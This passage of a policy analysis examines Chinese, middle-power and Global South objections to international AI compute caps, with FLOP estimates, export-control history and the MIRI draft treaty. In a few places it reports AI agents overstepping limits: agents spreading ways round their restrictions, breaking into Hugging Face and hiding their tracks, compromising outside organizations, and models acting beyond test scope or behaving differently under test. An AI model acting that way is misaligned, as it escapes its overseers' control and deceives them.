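Amodei's essay of September 12 was easy for Chinese critics to attack because he combined a call to slow down AI with a call for tighter restrictions on China. He asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei wrote that his measures "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes this sentence and reports that the essay mentions China 12 times.

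Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst whom the reporters quoted, called the combination contradictory. The two aims can fit together, since a longer lead would let American companies slow down without anyone overtaking them. But China would have to accept a larger disadvantage before negotiating. A government has good reason to refuse that sequence, even if it would accept a limit that started for everyone on the same day.

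The replies came within two days. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" with a safety argument added. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance.

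Journalists disagreed about what Guo was answering. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the reply as a response to the proposed chip restrictions, while the Global Times presents it as a response to the "slow down" narrative. The remarks in the Global Times mention neither chips nor the pace of development. They are an official rejection of Amodei's tone, and it would be a stretch to read them as a rejection of a slower pace, let alone a treaty.

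Qi (2026) gave the fullest version of the objection in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Global Times on September 16. The article compared two seemingly opposed American positions. Amodei wanted companies to slow down, while US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The experts in the article held that both positions serve to contain China and preserve American dominance.

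Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, attributed the calls for a slowdown to American companies' fear of losing their lead. He said they had become nervous as Chinese models improved quickly, and he did not expect them to slow down themselves: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed zero-sum thinking. He said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

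Much of this concerns motives, and a company can propose a fair rule for selfish reasons. The experts also explain both American support for a slowdown and American refusal of one as containment, so no American position would count against their theory. Qi does not introduce any of the three as an AI researcher, and none of them discusses whether the risks Amodei described are real.

Ma's prediction about behavior is more useful because inspectors with access to American data centers could test it. He expects American companies to cheat by continuing to train while others stop. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about its competitors. According to an analysis Fudan University published in July, the company wanted leading laboratories to pause together because one that stopped alone would fall behind.

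The lock-in problem would remain even if every American company obeyed a cap. A leader that stopped all large training runs on the cap's first day would still have its old models and chips. None of Qi's experts mentions grandfathering.

Ma's account of the motive also depends on whether China is catching up, since a freeze hurts a follower that is closing the gap but helps one that is falling behind. Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the best American and Chinese models differ in performance by only 2.7 percent, in which case a freeze would stop China just short of parity. But if Tang Jie of Zhipu AI is right that the gap may be widening, a freeze would protect China from falling further behind. Beijing would probably make similar public complaints either way, because governments don't like to announce that they are losing ground.

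### The two conditions

Two weeks before Amodei's essay, a social media account called Yuyuantantian set out terms for the coming AI talks between the US and China. The account has ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, and Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes it as a frequent channel for signals of official thinking. As state media, the post carries more weight than an ordinary editorial but less than a government statement.

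The first condition was a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". All participants would have to draw that line jointly.

A compute cap fits this condition badly in one respect, because it restricts training runs by size. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies whether the run would produce a dangerous hacking tool or a better translation system. Inspectors can check size in advance, which is a good reason to use FLOP, but negotiators still have to choose the number. Their choice determines whose companies have to stop. At the start of 2026, a ban above 10^25 would have stopped mainly American runs, and a ban above 10^24 would have stopped Chinese ones too. In practice, if China demanded that the line be drawn jointly, it would be demanding a say over the number. The MIRI draft would give China that say through a veto on the council.

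The second condition was that the United States prove its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Until then, no "substantive" discussions could take place. The post, as Bloomberg reports it, doesn't specify what "the same" refers to. The most natural reading is that American companies should face whatever rules the talks would impose on Chinese ones.

Yuyuantantian asked for equal application, not for an exemption, a higher limit for China, a later start or any other special treatment. On the narrow question of whether a cap should bind leaders and followers alike, its position is closer to that of the drafters of uniform caps than to that of their critics.

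Events in 2026 gave this condition some support. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), reports that OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 messages, including techniques for getting around their restrictions. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and covered their tracks. Khalid notes that neither case involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. When the Speaker of the House says American companies can regulate themselves, a Chinese official has grounds to ask what would bind them.

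Equal application would not prevent lock-in, however. Suppose a treaty lets every company keep the models it already has and bans every new run above 10^25 FLOP, with the same auditors in both countries. An American company keeps a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a Chinese company keeps one that took about 6 × 10^24. The rules are identical, so the treaty passes Yuyuantantian's test, although the American model used more than 80 times as much compute. To object, Beijing would have to use Liao's argument about early advantages and ask for different terms, such as an end to the exemption for old models or a looser limit for followers. Chinese officials and commentators appeal to both equal rules and unequal starting points, but the two arguments lead to different treaties.

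Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centers, which goes further than any audit the post requested. In return, American inspectors would have the same access in China. No Chinese official seems to have said whether Beijing would accept that.

### How little Beijing has said about a cap

The published accounts of Xi's speech, the position paper and Guo's reply contain no figure in FLOP, no proposal for an international limit on training and no explicit rejection of one. Beijing has had little reason to take a position, because the American government opposes limits and so nobody with the power to agree to a cap has offered one.

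The part of the position paper most relevant to compute caps is the right of every country to choose its own path of AI development. Read strictly, this right would rule out any cap imposed by outsiders. But states give up some freedom whenever they sign a treaty, and the same delegation asked for a global testing standard. The right is a better argument against a cap that two or three powers impose on the rest than against one that China helped to write.

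Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, made the clearest objection to limits as such at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount", he said, and nobody should restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post and adds that Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. The headline of another report, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), calls the speakers "leaders", but they were advisers and academics.

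Gao's objection would hold even if American companies obeyed a cap and Washington lifted its chip controls, so it is not really about equity. A country leading in AI could make the same objection, and Trump came close to doing so in Shenzhen two weeks earlier, when he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. If Gao speaks for the Chinese government, a looser allowance for China would not win the government's agreement unless the allowance was too loose to limit anything.

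Cai expects little cooperation between the two countries on core model capability, training data, advanced chips or military technology. She sees more promise in risks that cross borders, that no country can handle alone, and that both sides can address without opening their most sensitive technology. A treaty cap would meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because inspectors cannot confirm the size of a training run without close access to the chips and perhaps the code.

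### The American charge that China would gain and cheat

Some American analysts argue the reverse, that a slowdown would favor the follower. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. They say China is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. They argue that China could speed up because it would cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, whereas the Communist Party would decide whether anyone in China had to comply.

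They support the second step with history. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and faced no serious consequences. The Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms control agreements, while American institutions kept the United States to its own promises. Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI close to impossible to verify. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing an inspector could count has changed in between. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and go as fast as it can. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing the verification argument.)

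In this account, the follower's advantage depends almost entirely on cheating. If both sides obeyed a uniform cap with an exemption for old models, the American lead would last for years or shrink slowly, depending on the clauses about research. If China alone broke the rules, it could catch up with the United States and overtake it. Ma made the reverse argument in the Global Times, that American companies would keep advancing while others stopped. Both arguments about who would benefit from a broken treaty can be right, but they are much less informative about who would benefit if both sides complied.

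How much a cheater could gain depends on how many chips it could hide. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a covert run of 10^26 FLOP would take about nine and a half months on 10,000 hidden H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. On the 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared, it would take almost 500 years. A violation big enough to matter would therefore need thousands of chips running for months, which is harder to conceal than a phishing campaign. An inspector can learn little about whether someone broke a training cap from a finished model's hour-to-hour behavior.

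Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on smuggling is more of a problem for a cap. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over an alleged scheme to misstate where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If suppliers and governments don't know where the chips are, inspectors cannot be sure they have found them all. The same evasion also weakens the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, as they acknowledge when they call for much stricter enforcement.

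Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China has a strong preference for AI arms control is hard to square with what Chinese speakers have said. As evidence they cite Beijing's 2025 action plan for AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to in July 2026. By their own description, these proposals concern cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and neither would cap capability. If Beijing believed that a cap would let it catch up while American progress stopped, it had an excellent opportunity to support one in September, when the heads of the largest American companies asked for a slowdown. Instead, the Foreign Ministry talked of fear-mongering. Chinese leaders might have been holding out for better terms, but their response did not suggest that they already wanted a cap.

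### Beijing's own interest in control

Other evidence suggests that China could have a reason for limits that does not depend on a trick. In September, Xi told Trump that AI must stay "always under human control", according to the Chinese government's account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, told Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race (quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). His mention of brakes is the closest any of these official statements comes to calling for a slowdown, though he did not say what would trigger the brakes or who would apply them.

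China's institutions have changed along with its language. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the launch as part of a shift toward more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a senior legal scholar wants the central government to have the power to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. It also notes that an official white paper on arms control warns of growing dangers from the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses.

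Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that two company heads, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, have also spoken publicly about preparing for human-level AI, emphasizing safety evaluation and responsible deployment. *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, argues against the common American claim that China does not care about AI safety. Its host spent two weeks in the country in July and attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing.

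This evidence makes it unlikely that Chinese concern about AI is only for show, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a cap. The power to pause that the legal scholar describes would belong to the Chinese government and apply to companies in China. A government could want that power badly and still refuse to share it with foreign inspectors. Much of the official language is also about misuse. Liao worries about criminals and terrorists with access to open models. Bessent described the purpose of the talks similarly in May, when he told CNBC that the two countries should keep models away from "nonstate actors", as Semafor reports. Both governments could agree on that and still want the strongest possible models for themselves.

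### What the autumn talks produced

Trump and Xi agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva, a gap of more than two years that Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls remarkable for the world's leading AI powers.

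US and Chinese officials met in Manhattan on September 20, during a round of trade consultations. The US does not seem to have fulfilled either of Yuyuantantian's conditions by then, so they were probably bargaining positions, or else China did not regard the first meetings as "substantive". Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls, China's oldest complaint, were not on the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

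Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25 with an agreement on a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. The dialogue will cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both governments to use the September dialogue to discuss slowing AI development, but the announced results include nothing about pace.

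American specialists had modest hopes for the next round. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges, for example on how to test systems that behave differently once they recognize a test. Such exchanges would not require binding restraints on either side. When asked whether arms control suited AI at this stage, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He said the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

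On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. The new restrictions cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. The best chip Chinese buyers could get with a license was still the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. The summit was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

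BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on basic safety measures. Bessent afterward described a narrower firm commitment that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was also held as a separate session.

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military commitment. On that one subject, the governments met Yuyuantantian's first condition by jointly separating a security threat from technological rivalry. Nothing they announced would meet the second condition, because no result of the talks imposes a safety, disclosure or audit rule on an American company. They also announced no limit on training. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in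 Miami.

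## What do middle powers object to?

Middle powers, such as France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), have real AI resources or influence but no developer at the frontier. They have the most direct complaint about a compute cap, because it could forbid training runs that they can afford but have not yet carried out. A middle power may need only one more data center to reach the limit. By contrast, China has already trained models close to the frontier, and many poorer states have no training program for a cap to stop.

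### How close they are to a cap

France is the closest of the four. In October the Paris company Mistral announced Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. The company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

Those figures allow a rough estimate of Large 4's compute. A B200, the standard Blackwell chip, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 4,000 B200s would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, and at 20 percent about half as much. Large 4's total is therefore close to 10^25 FLOP and could be above or below it.

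A ban at 10^24 would have stopped Large 4 and almost certainly its predecessor, Large 3, which Mistral trained on 3,000 H200 chips. An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so that cluster would pass 10^24 in about ten days. A ban at 10^25 might have permitted Large 4 but would probably stop its successor. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, suggested to Franzen that even larger models would follow.

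An exemption for existing models would let Mistral keep Large 4 but not necessarily improve it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights in late October, which raised its coding and cyber-defense scores. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP of further training, which a tenth of Mistral's cluster could use up in about three days.

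The timing would also be bad for France. In Mistral's own chart of results on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, Large 4 scores 62 percent and the best Chinese model shown scores 61 percent. Franzen warns that the live leaderboard, which uses each model's best published setup, shows different results. But if the chart is roughly right, a low cap would stop Mistral just as it caught up with the Chinese companies that publish their weights.

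India's case rests more on planned data centers than on existing models. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* describes a plan by the Indian conglomerate Reliance and Nvidia for a one-gigawatt AI data center in Jamnagar, Gujarat. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. The table compares such a site with Mistral's cluster and with two limits that the United States proposed in 2025 for countries such as India and the UAE. It assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed and do nothing else.

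| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 Blackwell chips (Mistral's cluster) | 3 days | 1 month | 9 years |
| 50,000 H100s (proposed country quota) | 14 hours | 6 days | 19 months |
| 320,000 H100s (proposed limit for an approved company) | 2 hours | 22 hours | 3 months |
| 700,000 H100s (about one gigawatt) | 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks |

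Most chips in a large data center would be answering customers' requests, so training runs would take longer in practice. Still, a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would forbid runs that any of these sites could finish within about a month. A ban at 10^27 would not affect Mistral's present cluster for years, but it could stop India or the UAE soon after they completed a site of the largest kind. South Korea would have faced no American limit on its chips, so a treaty cap would be a new restriction there.

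### The American attempt at country limits

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, the closest thing so far to a compute limit for each country. It restricted exports of advanced chips but did not directly ban training runs. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the framework was meant to make the world's AI run "on American rails" while denying the technology to adversaries.

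The fullest account is *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It says the diffusion rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea | No limit |
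| 2 | Most of the world, including India, the UAE, Poland, Israel and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes | Presumption of refusal |

The quota for a tier 2 country was 49,901 H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. It covered the whole period to the end of 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) explains that chips delivered before 2025 did not count and that licenses were first come, first served. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count against the quota either.

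A government could double its quota by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's. A company could also apply for its own allowance, which would rise from 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. The company would need approval from four US government departments and would have to show that it was cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers. An Indian or Emirati company could therefore buy enough chips for a very large training run, but only by accepting conditions that went well beyond AI.

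Under the rule, American cloud companies would also have to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country.

CSIS argues that the quotas would have shrunk quickly, since 50,000 H100s equal only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. That conversion is a little misleading, because the smaller number of faster chips provides the same computing power. The quotas would have shrunk relative to the computing power of the United States and its close allies, which could keep buying chips without limit. An executive at an American chip company told the Carnegie Endowment that India would soon exceed its quota, partly because demand was growing for chips that run models for users.

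### What the capped governments said

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The rule put ten EU members in tier 1 and 17 in tier 2. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records members' complaint that this division would split the EU's single market. *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions".

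Poland's reaction is the most useful for judging a compute cap because the country was far from reaching its quota. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, said Poland was using less than 10 percent of it. He expected no harm that year or the next but called the limit a long-term problem, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the message to be that tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

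Some tier 2 states had no reason to complain. The framework let some buyers in the Middle East, who had previously needed a license for any advanced chip, buy small numbers without one. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the clarity and thought it was well placed to win approval for larger purchases. But Malaysia looked like the biggest loser, since its planned data centers would have made it the world's third-largest host by 2026.

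The quotas never took effect because the Trump administration withdrew the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status".

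Unequal treatment continued in a narrower form. The bureau formally removed most of the framework only on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. India had negotiated directly with the United States and reached an interim deal in February, which Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) presents as protection for India's AI plans.

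### From chip quotas to a treaty cap

The framework ended before anyone had to comply with it, so it is evidence of how governments react to a limit but not of how a limit affects their developers. Even the reactions are imperfect evidence, because the leader and its close allies were exempt.

Much of the anger was about rank. Poland and the Baltic states wanted to be in the same tier as Germany, and they did not object in their statements to quotas for India or the UAE. A uniform cap would satisfy that complaint, since Poland, Germany and the United States would all have the same limit. But France and South Korea would lose a privilege, because the framework would have let them train models of any size and a ban at 10^25 FLOP would not.

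Other complaints would remain under a uniform cap. A Polish minister objected to a quota more than ten times what his country was using, so a cap at 10^27 FLOP would not necessarily win over states far below it. CSIS gives a reason, distinguishing "you were never going to win anyway" from "you are not allowed to try." A uniform cap would also forbid the United States to try, but only after it had trained its strongest models.

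An import quota also affects hospitals and banks that only want to run a finished model, while a cap on training does not unless it includes rules on chips. For a country like India, where the chip executive expected much of the demand to come from running models, a treaty cap of 10^25 FLOP with free trade in chips could be less harmful than the framework. The MIRI draft's inspections of even small chip clusters would reduce that advantage.

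The framework's withdrawal is weak evidence that middle powers can defeat a limit. Nvidia and other American companies had also fought it, and a new administration had its own reasons to drop Biden's policy. A treaty would be different, because each government would have to decide whether to sign.

### Dependence on foreign AI

Middle powers' fear of depending on other countries' AI grew sharply after the June cutoff of Anthropic's strongest models. Washington lifted its ban on foreign users later that month, but by then European politicians were talking about a "kill switch". Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called his country's own AI capability the central question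 for its security.

On July 16, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with replies to such arguments. Reuters reviewed the cable, and The Jerusalem Post published its report. Rubio told diplomats to say that pausing narrow uses of a model, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch, and that there is "no government 'magic button.'" He also told them to argue against "AI sovereignty," the idea that a country should control the AI systems it relies on. The cable recommended American products as the best available and described building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that these sovereignty arguments were gaining ground in Europe.

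The cable is probably right that no official can switch off a model with a button. This makes little difference to a hospital in Manchester, because a government order and a nervous company had the same effect in June. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) argues that Washington cannot promise never to cut off its allies, but that it can set clear rules for when it would and eventually put those rules into law.

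A compute cap that exempted old models would make this dependence harder to escape. It would turn Rubio's advice against building rivals into law for any rival that needed a training run above the cap. A French government could object to such a treaty because it wants a model that Washington can't withdraw, even if it doesn't want superintelligence.

The dependence is older than any cap, though, and racing might not end it. Nolan cites figures from EU institutions that the EU gets more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside, and an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. On June 3, before the cutoff, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years, but American companies will keep expanding during that time unless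 something stops them.

A country can also reduce its dependence without a frontier model. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should focus on smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points justified an all-out race. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would leave room for that strategy, but a cap of 10^24 would make it much harder. Large 4 shows roughly what a European company can do at 10^25.

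Open-weight models also protect against losing access, since no foreign government can recall a downloaded copy. CSIS predicted that American limits would push tier 2 countries toward open models and thereby toward China, which publishes many of the best. A government worried only about the United States cutting off its access might not mind this, but one that wanted independence from both powers would still need a company like Mistral to train the next model.

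### Rule by two powers

The second political objection is about who decides, since only the United States and China would sit on the MIRI draft's Executive Council at first. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told Fortune, "We don't want to end up in a world where we have two hegemons". He was talking about AI in general, not this treaty, but his worry about domination applies to the council too. He also takes the dangers of AI seriously, and in 2023 he put the chance that it turns out catastrophic at 20 percent, as Scher and colleagues note.

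Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for starting the council with two states. The treaty would have to adapt quickly as methods improve, and each additional state whose consent was needed would slow it down. They expect the council to add states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", and they want as many countries as possible to join the treaty itself.

A middle power could accept all of that and still worry about how the council would use its power. France would have no vote on whether to lower the cap below what Mistral needs, or on when to raise it. The two members would own most of the chips needed to exploit an increase, and they could agree on a date for it that suited them both and not tell anyone else until that day.

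States that stayed out might still be constrained. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join voluntarily once they understand the risks, encouraged by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Where that fails, they mention economic sanctions. They also think a coalition led by the two powers could "sufficiently suppress other AI development" to remove the threat. India, which has long avoided formal alliances, could see this more as an order from two rivals than as a treaty.

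Some middle powers could bargain for a council seat. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and CSIS counts Japan and South Korea among the semiconductor heavyweights. A cap that relies on tracking chips would need all three countries. France, India and the UAE have less control over the supply chain and would have to use their markets, money or energy as leverage instead. A council open to states with leverage could therefore admit South Korea long before India, although India has 27 times as many people.

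If a larger council gave each of ten governments a veto, any one of them could block an urgent cut in the cap. Voting rules could reduce that problem. For example, the two powers might keep the right to tighten the cap temporarily, while loosening it would require a wider majority and a year's notice, to give middle powers time to buy chips.

### Why a middle power might want a cap anyway

States that are unlikely to win a race to superintelligence have the least to lose from stopping it. A government in Paris or Seoul that opposes a cap keeps its right to compete, but leaves the United States and China free to go ahead. If one of them succeeds, the middle power gets whatever the winner chooses to give it, and staying out of the race won't protect it if the attempt ends in catastrophe.

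In a simple model, whether a government prefers a cap to a race depends on how likely its own developers are to win. Suppose the government gives a cap 50 points, its own developers building superintelligence first 100, another country's developers doing so 20, and a catastrophe zero. Suppose also that a race ends in catastrophe 10 percent of the time. Scher and colleagues report that many experts give about that chance of human extinction from AI. If the country's developers would win with probability p, the race is worth 0.9 × (100p + 20(1 − p)) points. With a 70 percent chance of winning, the race is worth about 68 points, so the government prefers to race. With a 1 percent chance, it is worth about 19, and the cap is far better. The two options are equal at a 44 percent chance.

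These scores are invented, and the most important is the 20 points for someone else's victory. A close ally of the United States that expected to share generously in an American superintelligence might give that outcome 60. Racing would then be worth about 54 points even with a 1 percent chance of winning, slightly more than the cap. Rubio's cable tries to persuade allies that they are in this position, saying of American AI companies, "They build it. It's yours." The June cutoff and Washington's treatment of Poland and India in 2025 are evidence for a lower score. Even with a score of 60, if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, as Bengio estimated, racing is worth about 48 points, less than the cap.

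The 50 points for a capped world are also questionable, because they depend on the cap blocking superintelligence and little else. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would also stop ordinary commercial models like Mistral's, which would make the capped world worse for France. The argument is therefore stronger for a high cap, or a ban aimed narrowly at superintelligence, than for the strictest drafts.

A coalition of middle powers could adopt a cap without waiting for Washington and Beijing to propose one. It could open its own data centers to inspection and invite the United States and China to join on the same terms. Its members would have a say over the rules from the start, which would answer much of the objection to two countries setting them. The accidents of 2026 would give the coalition a good argument for involvement, since a model can do damage outside the country where it was trained. The German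 Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Anthropic found its models had compromised three outside organizations in July, and that models from Google and China's Moonshot had also acted outside the intended scope of their tests.

But a coalition that restrained only itself would achieve very little, since about 90 percent of the computing power would be outside it. It would need to put pressure on the United States and China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could do this by withholding machines and parts for new chips, although the two powers would keep the millions of chips they already own. The states with the most leverage also have close ties to Washington. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supply chains and counter Chinese AI development. India joined in February at the AI Impact Summit in New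 Delhi.

According to Nolan, a coalition of middle powers was a prominent topic at that summit, but in connection with sovereign AI. European reactions to the June cutoff also emphasized sovereign AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Such a consortium could afford much larger training runs than Mistral can, so its members would have more to give up if they later agreed to a cap. They would also be harder to leave out of the negotiations.

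## What do Global South states object to?

Governments in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, have said little about compute caps. Very few of these countries have trained a model near any proposed limit, so a cap would seem to do the others no harm. Their governments complain about a lack of chips, money and influence, and a treaty could ease or worsen each of these problems, depending on its terms.

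### The distance to a cap

The gap in computing power is very large. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a directory that lists 4,438 data centers in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. These counts are a crude measure because a building full of AI chips counts the same as one that hosts websites. By this measure, Germany is ahead of China.

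Investment is a better guide to who can build frontier models. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, of which $285.9 billion went to the United States, $12.4 billion to China and $5.9 billion to the United Kingdom. That left about $40 billion for all other countries, rich and poor. Many of the poorer ones also lack widespread internet access. In 2024, about 27 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries.

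However, a training run large enough to reach a low cap costs less than it may seem. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $1.4 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million, and one of 10^27 would cost $1.4 billion. Almost any government could pay for the 10^24 run, and many could pay for the 10^25 run. But most of them lack engineers, data and a budget for the failed attempts that come before a good run.

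A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore take away an option these states can afford but mostly don't yet know how to use. Scher and colleagues say the halt they propose might last decades, which is long enough for a country such as Kenya to train the people it needs. A ban at 10^27 would take away far less, since few developing countries will have a billion dollars to spend on one training run.

### Access to chips

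A state that refused to join the MIRI treaty in protest would lose access to AI chips, since members would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Scher and colleagues add that, if necessary, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in members' data centers or using AI models over the internet. A state that makes no chips of its own would therefore have little choice but to sign.

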